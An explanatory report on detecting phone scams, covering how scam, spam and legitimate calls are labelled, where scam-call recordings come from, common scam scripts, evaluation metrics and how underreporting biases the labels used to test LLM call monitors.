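# Detecting fraud in phone conversations, and what scam-call research implies for testing AI monitors of calls

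## What is being classified when software listens to a call for fraud?

Phone-fraud detection means telling scam calls apart from all other calls. A scam call uses deception to obtain money, access or sensitive information. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) cites US government figures showing that Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025, with a median loss of $1,835, higher than for any other means of contact. For years the main defences were lists of bad numbers and classifiers trained on the words scammers use. Defences now also include large language model (LLM) monitors, which judge from a call's audio or transcript whether fraud is under way. Some of these calls are AI-mediated, meaning that an AI system speaks for one side, or answers or screens the call.

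In a hypothetical call, a woman's phone rings and shows her bank's name. The caller says he works on the bank's fraud desk and asks whether she has just spent £640 at an electronics shop. She has not. He says he can still stop the payment, but needs her to read him a six-digit code that is about to arrive by text. The man does not work for the bank, and the code authorises a transfer out of her account.

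### Before, during or after

*It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences against scam calls by whether they act before, during or after the call.

Before the woman answers, software can use little more than the caller's number, which the caller can fake because phone protocols have no built-in check on it. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Google gets around this for some banks. The phone checks with a participating bank's app whether the bank really placed the call and ends the call if it did not, which requires neither a conversation nor a language model.

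Once she has picked up, a detector can use the words spoken so far. Altwlkany and colleagues list this as one reason calls are harder to police than text messages, since the content isn't available in advance and must be analyzed as a live stream. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a real case similar to the invented one. A man named Majik took a convincing call that seemed to come from his bank, saw a warning on his phone while the caller was still talking, hung up, and found no fraudulent charge in his bank's app. Because Google chose this anecdote, it shows that an in-call warning can work, but not how often.

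After the call, a classifier has the whole conversation, including the request for the code and the woman's answer. It can add the number to a blocklist or label the call for training the next detector. But as Shen and colleagues point out, victims often hand over money or information during the call.

### Scam, spam and legitimate

Most unwanted calls are not scams. Nomorobo, a call-blocking company, runs a honeypot of 300,000 phone lines that attract and record unwanted calls. These lines took about 76 million calls in 2025. Nomorobo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) classifies roughly 75% of them as spam, 15% as scams and 10% as "other", which includes weather alerts and missing-person notices. Spam here means unwanted calls that are not fraud, typically aggressive marketing for what is usually an actual product. Hard benign calls are legitimate calls that resemble scams, such as a call from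 a bank's real fraud desk about a £640 payment.

The line between spam and scam is much less firm than those percentages suggest. One common robocall (an automated call with a recorded or artificial voice) tells business owners that their Google listing needs attention and that they should press 1. Nomorobo counted 320,721 of these and filed them under spam, while Altwlkany and colleagues class the same kind of call as a scam. Both had recordings, but whether the call is a scam depends on what happens after somebody presses 1. Calls in Nomorobo's two categories can also sound alike. Its sample of a solar-panel sales call, filed as spam, asks whether the homeowner still pays over $100 for electricity, and its sample of a "utility discount" scam asks the same thing in nearly the same words. For a study of 4.5 million transcripts, Nomorobo's researchers used ChatGPT to sort calls into spam and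 scam. Testing an LLM monitor against labels of that kind would partly measure whether two language models agree.

Lead generation is a borderline case because it can be lawful and still treat people badly. Websites collect details from people who want, for example, a health insurance quote, and sell those details to companies that call them. The slides of *Understanding data collection brokerage and spam in the lead marketing ecosystem* describe researchers who created user profiles, submitted their details to health lead-generation sites and then tried to opt out. Opting out by phone reduced the calls, but no method stopped them.

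Debt collection is hard to classify for a different reason: real collectors, like scammers, call without invitation, ask people to confirm who they are, and demand money soon. According to the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, robocalls to collect a debt are not illegal, while robocalls that sell debt relief are illegal and almost always scams. NCLC's *Spam & Telemarketing* adds that debt-collection robocalls to a mobile phone are illegal unless the recipient has consented. Nomorobo has sued four collection agencies over automated calls to its honeypot lines. Two calls with identical wording can therefore differ in legality because only one recipient consented, which a monitor cannot hear in the call. Deception is a better target for a speech detector than illegality or unwantedness, though a transcript does not always reveal deception either.

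*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) allowed a third label, "uncertain", for items that even expert annotators could not classify without outside information such as the sender's address. This label was applied to 802 of the 2,742 samples, or 29%. Most of these were messages and screenshots, so the share for calls may be quite different, but a test set that contains only clear scams and clear non-scams probably leaves out the hardest cases.

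### A number, a call, a turn or a request

Detectors also differ in what they classify. A blocklist classifies phone numbers. Robocall researchers often classify campaigns, which are groups of calls that share a script. For example, SnorCall, a system described in a USENIX publication that extracts the content of robocalls, found over 700 Social Security scam campaigns containing about 5,000 calls. Counting by call rather than by campaign gives the largest campaigns most of the weight.

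Most tests of language models score whole calls, but a monitor that listens live has to judge after every turn. In the in-call detector of Shen and colleagues, the model receives the conversation so far each time a speaker finishes and returns "FRAUD" or "SAFE". In one of their examples, an airline agent helps a customer rebook a flight, and the detector wrongly flags the call at the fifteenth utterance, when the agent mentions a payment. A second version of the prompt also lets the model return "UNCERTAIN" and wait. With that option, the detector settles on "SAFE" at utterance 28, the end of the conversation.

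A false-alarm rate per turn is different from a rate per call, so a reader has to know which one a paper reports. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent turns and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an innocent 28-turn call is 1 − 0.99²⁸, or about 25%. The true figure would normally be lower, because each verdict rests on mostly the same text as the one before, so real errors are not independent.

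Some datasets divide conversations differently. *PreScam* (2026) contains 11,573 scam conversations from reports to the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker, so it covers only scams that somebody reported. It splits each conversation into initial contact, engagement and termination, and splits the engagement further into rounds. A separate label records whether the person fell for the scam. *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone*, by Kang, Choi and colleagues, presents a voice-phishing benchmark with four tasks. The models' accuracy stayed low on two of them, naming the topic and recognising the structure of the dialogue.

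The smallest useful unit to classify may be the request. Until the caller asks for a security code, nearly everything he has said could have come from the real bank. A pre-request intervention, which is a warning or check before that point, therefore has to rely on weaker evidence. Software can also ignore what is said and watch for the harmful act. For example, Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a warning that appears when a user opens a participating banking app while sharing their screen on a call with a number outside their contacts. The user must then wait 30 seconds before continuing.

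### Who is speaking, and where the monitor sits

In the invented call, one human rings another, and a monitor on the woman's phone receives both voices or a transcript of them. Google's Scam Detection works this way. It runs on a small language model, Gemini Nano, on Pixel 9 and later phones and on simpler models on older Pixels, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. According to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*, the feature is off by default and keeps no audio or transcript. Keeping no record is good for privacy, but it means researchers can't later check whether a warning was right. The form of the input also matters. In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams*, Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs 100 Turkish calls and found that the models consistently did better with transcripts,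 even uncorrected ones, than with raw audio.

When an AI calls a person, a monitor on that person's phone gets the same kind of evidence, and the artificial voice is only limited evidence of fraud because both fraudsters and ordinary customers can use one. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) studies AI models as scam callers, a role that used to require human operators. Pixel 11 owners can have Google's assistant ring businesses for them, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026), and Meta's Muse does the same for paying subscribers in the US. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, asks whether letting Muse call on a customer's behalf might count as a reasonable adjustment, the British legal term for accommodating a disability. An AI that asks about somebody else's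 account will look a lot like an impostor to a bank's staff, so honest AI callers add benign calls that are hard to tell from fraud. The company that runs the calling agent could also place a monitor on its own side, where it could read the agent's instructions, and an instruction to pose as a bank is far better evidence than anything in the audio.

The reverse arrangement, a human caller and an AI answerer, is already common. iPhones, Pixels and Galaxy phones can ask unknown callers to identify themselves before the phone rings (Knutsson, 2026, *Make unknown callers explain why they're calling*). Pixels offer both this screening and in-call Scam Detection (Sholtz, 2026, *These Android Phones Have Built-In Spam Call Protection That Actually Works*), so one phone can judge the same call twice on different evidence. *Robot Operator* (2026) describes a home robot that answers the phone and passes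 on only the calls it classes as safe, which makes the answerer and the monitor one system. Such a system can question the caller, which a silent monitor cannot do, but it receives only what the caller is willing to tell a machine. The man from the invented call would say he was ringing from the fraud desk about a payment, just as the real fraud desk would, and he would not ask for the code until the woman came on the line.

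Calls with an AI on both ends are already possible. *Zoom will let you add a fully AI receptionist at work* (Hale, 2026) reports that Zoom now sells its AI receptionist to businesses regardless of their phone provider. Gemini and Muse, in turn, phone businesses. The operator of either AI could run a monitor with access to the call audio and its own agent's instructions, but not the other agent's instructions. Because no person is on the line to read a warning, a flag has to trigger an action automatically, such as ending the call, withholding a piece of data, or bringing in a human.

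### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor judges 1,000 invented calls, of which 100 are scams.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not a scam | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A grid like this is called a confusion matrix. Prevalence, the share of all monitored calls that are scams, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of scam calls that the monitor flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate calls that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are scams, 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision draws on both rows, so it falls as scams get rarer even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 93.5%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 90%.

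The table has no row for spam, so someone has to choose where to count it. Here it counts as legitimate because it is not fraud. Suppose 40 of the 900 legitimate calls are about Google business listings, and the monitor flagged 30 of them. Those 30 are false alarms under Nomorobo's labels but correct detections under the labels of Altwlkany and colleagues. Switching to the second set of labels raises precision from 64% to 88%, cuts the false-positive rate from 5% to 1.7%, and lowers recall slightly to 79%, even though the monitor is the same.

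These figures also depend on a threshold. Many detectors give each call a score and flag those above a cut-off, so lowering the cut-off raises both recall and the false-positive rate. ROC-AUC summarises performance across all cut-offs as the probability that a random scam call scores higher than a random legitimate one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented calls form 90,000 pairs of one scam and one legitimate call (100 × 900). If the scam call scored higher in 83,700 of them, ROC-AUC would be 0.93. A model that returns only "FRAUD" or "SAFE" provides no score for ranking calls, so its tester gets a single confusion matrix unless the prompt also asks for a number.

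Even that matrix may not be stable. In *Combating Phone Scams with LLM-based Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the same conversations through five LLMs five times each and found that a model could change its verdict between runs. The lowest recall they measured on real calls was 0.72, which means the model missed 28 of every 100 scam calls, though not necessarily the same 28 each time. Recall also depends on the scammers in the recordings as much as on the monitor. If an AI makes the calls, or the monitor answers them itself, the definitions still apply but the numbers may not. The question is therefore which measurements made on human scam calls remain valid for testing an LLM monitor.

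## Where do recordings of scam calls come from, and what patterns do they show?

Researchers rarely hear a scammer talking to a real victim. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues, 2023) notes that people don't usually record their calls, and that victims may be too embarrassed to share a recording that also contains their financial details. Nearly every country also restricts the collection and release of such calls, according to *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), and the public version of the Chinese dataset TeleAntiFraud-28k omits the real recordings and contains only synthetic dialogues. Most recordings of real scammers therefore come from honeypots, hobbyists who keep scammers talking, researchers who call scammers themselves, or the police, and only the police recordings include a genuine target.

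### Who is on the line, and who is missing

Honeypots collect far more calls than any other source, but very little conversation. *Phoneypot* (Gupta, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes an early one, built with Nomorobo, that received 1.3 million calls in seven weeks of 2014. Previous customers had given up its 39,696 numbers because of unwanted calls. The system sent every caller a busy tone, so it recorded no speech, only who rang which number and when.

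Altwlkany and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 numbers between June 2025 and February 2026, answered some of the calls they received. They recorded 220,301 calls to US numbers and deleted those under five seconds, which left 197,765. Only about a quarter of these contained any voice, and speech filled at least 25% of the recording in only 20,328. The researchers set that threshold because transcription software outputs words nobody said when the audio is silent. The most common word in the transcripts of near-silent recordings was "thank", a known error of the software they used. They released 724 US transcripts, each checked by a person.

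A honeypot line doesn't belong to a real customer, so a scammer working from stolen customer records has no reason to call it. The released recordings are all robocalls, which leaves out human callers, such as a man claiming to be from a fraud desk. Altwlkany and colleagues dropped every caller ID that appeared only once in their call records to protect people who had misdialled, but this would also remove a scammer who displays a new number on each call.

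Scambaiters, who pose as victims to waste scammers' time, supply much longer conversations. Wood and colleagues collected 825 scambaiting videos from YouTube and threw out about 60%, leaving 341 transcripts that cover 90 hours. Nearly all of the transcripts came from six channels, and 129 came from a single channel. The scams were all American, and 138 of the calls were Social Security scams.

These recordings overrepresent scammers who are easy to fool. In *Beyond the Prank*, Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who bait technical-support scammers, and the interviewees described how call centres try to screen them out. Some scammers ask for a code shown in the fake virus warning, to check that the caller saw it. Others ask for a ZIP code and hang up if it doesn't fit the phone number. Scambaiters also publish only selected calls. Wood and colleagues think this is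 probably a good thing, since it removes short calls in which the scammer quickly saw through the act. For testing a monitor, it is a drawback because it leaves out the most careful scammers.

Some researchers collect recordings by calling scammers themselves, with no audience to entertain. In a technical-support scam, a web page claims that the user's computer is infected and gives a number to call. For *Dial One for Scam*, Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis (2016) called 60 such numbers once each, gave the scammers access to disposable virtual machines and recorded everything. Their sample covers only this type of scam, in which the target places the call, and the calls end after the scammer gives a price because the researchers refused to pay criminals. Scambaiters often go further. Some of those interviewed by Alsyefi and colleagues keep fake banking sites ready for the payment stage,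 and one acted out a trip to buy gift cards, using sound effects for the drive and playing the store clerk.

The police can obtain calls with real targets. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026) uses 14,030 voice-phishing conversations from the Korean National Police Agency. These exclude calls that never came to police attention, probably including most of those in which the target hung up at once. Kim and colleagues sensibly withhold the scam conversations so that fraudsters can't reuse them as scripts, but as a result outsiders can't check the labels or run another monitor on the same calls.

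### How the listener changes the call

Altwlkany and colleagues' honeypot answered calls with a message saying that the number was not in service and that recording would start in five seconds. Each time the researchers switched from rejecting calls to answering them this way, incoming calls dropped, sometimes tenfold. They suspect that the callers' software detects an answering machine and then avoids that number and neighbouring ones. The whole honeypot switched at once, so there was no comparison group, but the drop recurred over several switches. If their explanation is right, it would also account for many of the silent recordings, because such software plays its message only after it detects that a person has picked up.

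The person playing the victim also affects the conversation. In the technical-support calls that Wood and colleagues transcribed, the scambaiters spoke 54% of the words. Miramirkhani and colleagues posed as beginners who followed every instruction, and they spoke only 28% of the words in the five calls they had professionally transcribed. Scambaiting calls therefore test a monitor on a much more talkative target than the researchers' calls do, and nobody knows which is closer to a real victim. According to Wood and colleagues, scambaiters also tend to play the ideal victim at first and lead the scammer further astray as the call goes on. Scambaiting recordings are therefore least realistic towards the end, when the scammer usually asks for money.

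*Anatomy of a Scam Call*, a paper from August 2026, tested whether scammers behave differently depending on how old the target seems. It randomly varied the target's apparent age in a study of 10,211 calls over 54 days, which were also used to test early detection. Randomisation separates the effect of apparent age from other reasons older people might receive different calls, such as having had the same number for decades. The scammers' effort rose by about 15% for each additional decade of apparent age, but their requests did not change. If that increase compounds, a target who seems to be 80 gets about twice as much effort as one who seems to be 30 (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.0).

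Gupta and colleagues had found no sign that US states with the largest share of elderly residents received more calls. Their evidence was weak because it relied on area codes, which are a poor guide to who owns a number. Still, the two results are consistent if scammers dial widely and decide how hard to try once they hear who has answered. In that case, a monitor that treats persistence as a warning sign would catch a larger share of scam calls to older people than to younger people, while one that detects the scammer's request should do about equally well at any age. Testing for this difference would require calls with targets of different ages.

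### Scripts

The callers in *Anatomy of a Scam Call* recycled their scripts, and much of what they asked for was identity details. Wood and colleagues had earlier worked out a way to extract such scripts from transcripts automatically. Their software first assigned each thing the scammer said to one of 50 topics, such as legal charges or obtaining a gift card. It then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a call passes through a small number of unobserved states. Each state tends to produce certain topics and has a fixed probability of leading to each other state. Leaving aside how the call starts, the probability of a sequence of states and topics is

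∏ P(stateₜ | stateₜ₋₁) × P(topicₜ | stateₜ),

where t counts the scammer's utterances. The fitting procedure looks for the probabilities that make the real transcripts most likely.

The best model for Social Security scams had 11 states, and the one for refund scams had nine. In these two types and in technical-support scams, the states formed the same four stages: a greeting, an explanation of the problem, instructions, and an attempt to get money. To check the models, three of the researchers labelled one transcript of each type by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between their labels and the model's was between 0.52 and 0.61 for these three types and 0.28 for reward scams, which had little data. One transcript per type is a limited check, though the stages also match what the researchers had noticed when reading the calls.

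Scam calls can include oddly specific details. In the Social Security script, a fake officer describes an abandoned car containing blood and drugs, says the target's Social Security number is linked to the crime, and gets angry when interrupted. The officer may ask roughly how much the target has in the bank, and a fake supervisor may take over before the payment. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) gives a similar Korean example. The caller claims to be an investigator from the Seoul prosecutors' office working on an identity theft case. He asks whether the target knows a certain man, then says officers seized credit cards and illegal bank accounts while arresting a fraud ring.

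Because the openings are so standard, a classifier can tell scripts apart early. Wood and colleagues trained one to recognise which of the four types a call belonged to, and it reached F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 85% to 95% from the scammer's first utterance alone. But they trained and tested it only on scam calls, so these scores don't measure how well it can tell a scam from a legitimate call. A scammer using the Social Security script opens by naming the Social Security Administration, and a real official would open the same way.

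Technical-support scams leave more room for improvisation. Miramirkhani and colleagues counted more than 12 ways of "proving" an infection. In 67% of the calls, the scammer pointed to a list of stopped Windows services, which are normal on a healthy computer. In 40%, he ran a command that lists files and typed a virus warning while it ran, so that the warning looked like the computer's output. Scammers took 17 minutes on average to name a price, which averaged $290.90. Those figures are a decade old, but the scam still relies on remote access to the target's computer. Much of the false evidence is therefore on the screen, where a monitor that has only the call's audio can't check it.

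### Office hours and borders

Scammers call mostly during working hours, according to *Anatomy of a Scam Call*, and unwanted callers in general have done the same for years. The 2014 honeypot received about 33,000 calls on a weekday and 8,000 on a weekend day. In Altwlkany and colleagues' data, 61% of calls to US numbers came between 9 and 5 on weekdays, hours that make up only 24% of the week. The share was 70% for numbers in other countries. Real banks and businesses also call mostly at these times, so the time of a call does little to distinguish a scam from a hard benign call.

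The US is unusual in other respects. Over the collection period, each available US number received an average of 693 calls, compared with about four for each number elsewhere. Altwlkany and colleagues used a ChatGPT model to sort the transcripts by category. Among the calls it could categorize, financial services made up 59.7% outside the US and 29.7% in the US. A third of US calls included a callback number, compared with 1.8% elsewhere, where callers more often wanted the target to press a key. Only 119 of more than 570,000 caller IDs appeared in both US and non-US calls.

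These figures cover robocalls of all kinds. The honeypot had numbers in 65 countries, but Britain accounts for half of the non-US calls and Poland for another 13%. The comparison is good evidence that recall measured on American scripts may not hold abroad, but it provides little evidence about most of the other countries individually.

### Labels from public complaints

Honeypots provide many phone numbers but little speech, and looking up the numbers is an unreliable way to label the calls. Gupta and colleagues read complaints on 800notes, a public forum about unwanted calls, and found users with opposite opinions about the same number. In one case, users disagreed about whether the caller was a major bank. Both sides could have been right, because a scammer can display a bank's real number. Gupta and colleagues also suspected that scammers post favourable reviews of their own numbers.

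Miramirkhani and colleagues found the same problem when they looked up 1,581 numbers that they already knew belonged to technical-support scams. Together, the lookup services they tried recognised only 27.4% of the numbers, and some phone apps listed a few of them as legitimate computer businesses with positive reviews. Complaints often arrive days or weeks after the first call, but one scambaiter in the 2026 interviews said that scam numbers are often active for less than a day. A complaint about a number is therefore weak evidence about any particular call from it, so test-set labels should be based on what the caller said.

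### Keeping repeated scripts out of the test

Developers usually train a detector on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. If they divide the calls at random, recycled scripts end up in both parts. If a dataset contains 20 recordings of each script and 80% of the calls go into training, the chance that a given test call has none of the other 19 recordings of its script in the training data is 0.2¹⁹, or effectively zero. With three recordings per script, it is still only 4%. The detector can then score well by recognising wording from its training data, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new script. *Targeting the Needle, Ignoring the Haystack* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard detectors tend to rely on a scam's background story instead of the deceptive intent, and so often fail to generalise.

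The remedy is to put all calls from one caller, or all calls that share a script, on the same side of the split. Splitting by caller is the minimum, because callers often ring repeatedly. In *Understanding data collection brokerage and spam in the lead marketing ecosystem*, callers rang the same recipient 6.2 times on average, and in one case 151 times. But caller ID does not reliably identify scammers who fake and rotate their numbers, so splitting by script is safer.

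Grouping calls by script also takes care. Altwlkany and colleagues used software that clusters transcripts by shared wording, and it split the Google-listing robocall into two clusters of 245 and 239 calls. A developer who trained on one cluster and tested on the other would wrongly believe the test script was new. The software also left 72% of the US transcripts unclustered, and some of these could still be variants of one another.

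Call records can also identify related calls. The same researchers grouped caller IDs that had called the same honeypot number within 24 hours of each other, without using what the callers said. Transcripts from the same group were more alike than those from different groups, with an average similarity of 0.73 against 0.52 for US calls. Putting each group entirely in either the training or the test data would also keep together some related calls that a comparison of wording misses. Test calls for an LLM monitor need the same separation even if the monitor wasn't trained on the dataset, because its developers may have put example calls in the prompt or adjusted the instructions until they worked on those recordings.

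Splitting the scam calls differently cannot make up for a shortage of legitimate ones. Honeypots supply almost none, because legitimate callers have no reason to ring an unused number. The few that Altwlkany and colleagues found include a town's notice about a hazardous-waste collection and a Chicago alderman's invitation to a turkey giveaway, both easy to tell from scams. Kim and colleagues had to take their legitimate calls from other sources or simulate them. When scam and legitimate calls come from different sources, they can also differ in sound quality, length or transcription style, so a detector can score well by recognising the source of a call rather than detecting fraud.

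## Who reports scams, and what does silence do to the labels?

A scam call to a real person usually gets its label because that person complained. The Korean police recordings and the conversations in *PreScam* exist because somebody reported a scam, and a phone company mostly has to rely on customers to tell it which scams its monitor missed. Research on who reports scams is scattered across crime surveys, interviews with victims and official statistics. The findings agree that far more victims tell their bank than tell the police, and that those who tell the police are not a random sample of victims.

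### The bank hears first

In England and Wales, interviewers for the Crime Survey ask a sample of people aged 16 and over about crimes they experienced in the past year, whether or not they reported them. From their answers, the Office for National Statistics estimates 4.5 million incidents of fraud in the year to June 2026. Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 348,944 direct reports over the same period, about one for every 13 incidents. The reporting rate for individuals may be even lower, because the service also takes reports from businesses, which the household survey leaves out, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales*.

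Those figures cover every kind of fraud. ONS found that victim and offender had no contact in 79% of incidents in the year to March 2025. A phone call was the first contact in 39% of the rest. That is about 8% of all incidents, or 340,000 a year. The overall reporting rate therefore mostly reflects frauds such as the misuse of card details, and the rate for scam calls could be quite different.

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,173 U.S. adults, 6% of whom said that a scammer had personally tricked them out of money in 2025. Gallup puts U.S. adults' total losses at $68 billion, more than four times the $16 billion that people reported to the FTC. The estimate is imprecise because a few very large losses pull up the average, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval ($33 billion to $114 billion) is twice the FTC's figure.

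Gallup also asked where victims had reported the scam, using 472 cases in which the respondent or someone in the same household had lost money. Victims had told at least one organisation in 79% of cases. They had told the bank in 55% of cases, a payment app in 25%, state or local police in 18%, and the FTC or federal law enforcement in 13%. AARP (2025), an American organisation for people over 50, found similar rates of reporting to the authorities, with 21% of fraud victims telling local police and 14% telling the FBI or FTC. Only about 43% had warned other people, such as family and friends.

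Victims go to the bank because they want their money back. This was the main reason for reporting fraud in the Home Office's *Understanding the cyber crime and fraud victim journey* (2025), which is based on interviews with 56 victims in England and Wales. Some of them assumed that the bank would then inform the police. The woman in the invented call about the £640 payment would probably ring her real bank, ask for a refund and consider the matter reported. Banks therefore hold many more labels than the police do. But banks label payments, so testing a monitor that judges calls requires matching those payments to calls.

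*A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (Houtti, Roy and colleagues, 2024) asked 8,369 people in 12 countries about their most recent scam. On average, 37% said they had not reported it to anyone. The paper calls these people victims, but they include people who were targeted without success and so had less reason to report. Others said they had wanted to report the scam but didn't know how. Counting them, about half made no report. Among those who did report, 27% went to the authorities. The authorities therefore heard about roughly one scam in seven, close to Gallup's 13% even though the questions differed.

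In that survey, South Korea was the only country where calls and texts were the most common ways for scammers to make contact, and 54% of the people scammers targeted there told no one. But of those who reported, 57% went to the authorities, compared with 16% in South Africa. Even in South Korea, then, police recordings cover only a minority of the people scammers targeted.

### Why people say nothing

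Many victims expect nothing to come of a report. Among the victims in Gallup's survey who hadn't reported, 75% thought it wouldn't help them get their money back, 64% thought it wouldn't stop future scams, and 58% were unsure where to report. Their pessimism has some basis, since two-thirds of all victims recovered nothing and 53% of those who had reported were dissatisfied with the outcome. AARP describes police officers who tell victims of gift-card scams that no crime took place because the victims gave the money away.

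Not knowing how to report a scam is more common in poorer countries. Houtti and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.82 between national income per head and the share of people who wanted to report but did not know how. Reports from poorer countries are therefore likely to be the least complete, and those countries also tend to have the fewest surveys to check them against.

Shame is harder to measure, because someone too ashamed to report a scam may also be too ashamed to mention it to an interviewer. ONS found shame, embarrassment or self-blame in 13% of fraud incidents, but that average includes incidents in which the fraudster never spoke to the victim. In the Home Office interviews, people who had dealt with the fraudster by phone or face to face were more likely to feel guilty for not spotting the deception. They were also more likely to see what happened as a crime, which made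 people more willing to report it. A few reported because they felt guilty and wanted to undo some of the damage. A phone conversation could therefore raise or lower the chance of a report, and 56 interviews are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

Some older victims hide a scam from their families because they fear losing their independence more than they fear losing the money. Parti and Tahir (2023) interviewed 35 Virginians aged 60 and over for *If We Don't Listen to Them*, though 19 of them mostly described what had happened to other people. In one account, a victim's two sons took away her checkbook and credit cards, which left her dependent on them for groceries. A developer who collected labels for a monitor from relatives would miss the scams that victims hide.

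Victims are also more likely to report larger losses. Gallup found that they reported 3% of scams under $125 to federal authorities, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more. About half of all victims fell in the middle band. If the rest split evenly between the other two, scams of $2,000 or more make up a quarter of all scams but 44% of federal reports, while scams under $125 make up another quarter but only 7% of reports. These shares are uncertain because only 59 people in the sample had reported to a federal body. Still, a test set built from such reports would overrepresent scams with large losses.

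### Scams the victim doesn't recognise

All of these reasons apply only to victims who know they were scammed. AARP's *8 in 10 Fraud Victims May Not Know They've Experienced a Scam* reports an attempt to measure how many do. In a 2021 survey, researchers described 26 common scams without calling them scams. They asked people whether they had been in a similar situation in the past year and whether they had spent money as a result. In April and May 2022, they went back to 890 people who had said yes and, without reminding them of the first survey, asked whether they had lost money to a scam. Of these, 81% said they had not. Among those aged 50 and over, 16% acknowledged a loss, compared with 23% of younger people.

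AARP's researchers suggest that people who said no either did not know they had been scammed, had forgotten, or were too embarrassed to admit it. The study's design cannot separate these explanations. Some of the 890 may also never have been scammed. Charity scams were among the most common types in the study, and nobody checked the original payments, so a person who recalls giving money after an appeal like the one described may have given it to a real charity.

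The 81% is therefore better read as an upper limit on unrecognised fraud than as an estimate of it. Houtti and colleagues cite earlier studies of people known to be fraud victims, about half of whom admitted it. Even this lower rate of denial is a serious problem for labels, because a victim who is sure the call was genuine will not report it and may defend it if asked. One person told Parti and Tahir about a woman who was still furious six months later with the acquaintances who had stopped her paying for a lottery prize.

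Victims can also take time to recognise a scam. Reports of investment fraud in Britain rose by 31% in 2025, and Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026) attributes part of the rise to when victims realise what has happened. If a developer closes a test set one month after the calls and labels every call without a complaint as legitimate, some scams will be mislabelled because their victims haven't found out yet.

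Complaints can be wrong too, like the contradictory ones on 800notes, but silence is the larger problem for recall.

### Counts that change when fraud does not

The number of reports is a poor guide even to whether fraud is rising. According to the ONS, the Crime Survey's estimate of fraud rose by 31% in the year to March 2025, while reports to Action Fraud, as the British reporting service was then called, fell by 4%.

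Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud on 4 December 2025, and an ONS action plan describes several changes that affect the count. The old system did not check whether a victim and an industry body had reported the same fraud. The new one is designed to compare victims' reports with those from Cifas, a fraud-prevention body for businesses, and cancel confirmed duplicates. Cifas reports used to be held only as information, but now count as crimes if they meet the official rules. The plan also included a media campaign for January 2026, which could be expected to increase reporting.

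In the year to June 2026, direct reports rose by 15% and the survey estimate by 11%. ONS attributes some of the increase in reports to the better system. Reports from UK Finance, the banking industry's body, rose by 79% to about a million, mainly because of more engagement with its members. A developer who trained a detector on one year's reports and tested it on the next year's would be testing it on a different mix of cases, even if scammers had not changed their behaviour.

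Reports that mention AI are an even weaker guide. The City of London Police, which runs Report Fraud, counted 193 reports in 2024–25 in which victims identified AI as a factor, and 956 in 2025–26. Reported losses in these cases rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Criminals may well have used AI more, but victims may also have become more suspicious of it, and the reporting system changed four months before the end of the second year. The count also depends on victims noticing that AI was used. One victim invested after watching a video of a celebrity's endorsement and only later found warnings that it was probably AI-generated.

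How people are asked also affects how often they report AI. The 956 reports are about 0.3% of a year's direct reports to Report Fraud, whereas 12% of the scams described to Gallup involved AI or a deepfake, according to the victim or a household member. The countries and the mix of scams differ, but Gallup also asked everyone whether AI was involved. The FBI received over 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, and it also believes the true number may be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The artificial voices that victims notice are probably the less convincing ones, so a voice detector tested on victims' reports would be tested on the easier fakes, while the most convincing ones would be labelled as human callers.

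### Language models as complaint sorters

Complaints also need sorting before they can serve as labels. The complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau puts frauds and scams in a single category, "fraud or scam". *Building a Scam Narrative Corpus with Ensemble Learning*, a 2025 work in progress by Chadalavada, Huang and Staddon, used language models to separate them. It counted a complaint as a scam if somebody had tricked the person into a harmful action, and as other fraud if the harm happened without the person's consent.

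Their sorter asked Gemini one question and GPT-4 two, and labelled a complaint a scam only if all three answers indicated one. On 300 complaints that the researchers had labelled by hand, precision was 0.95 and recall 0.84. These scores are probably somewhat too high, since the researchers used the same 300 complaints to refine the prompts. They then ran the sorter on 2,569 more complaints. It labelled 1,333 of them as scams, and precision was 0.97 in a random sample of 133 of those. Nobody checked the 1,236 complaints it rejected, so its recall on the larger set is unknown.

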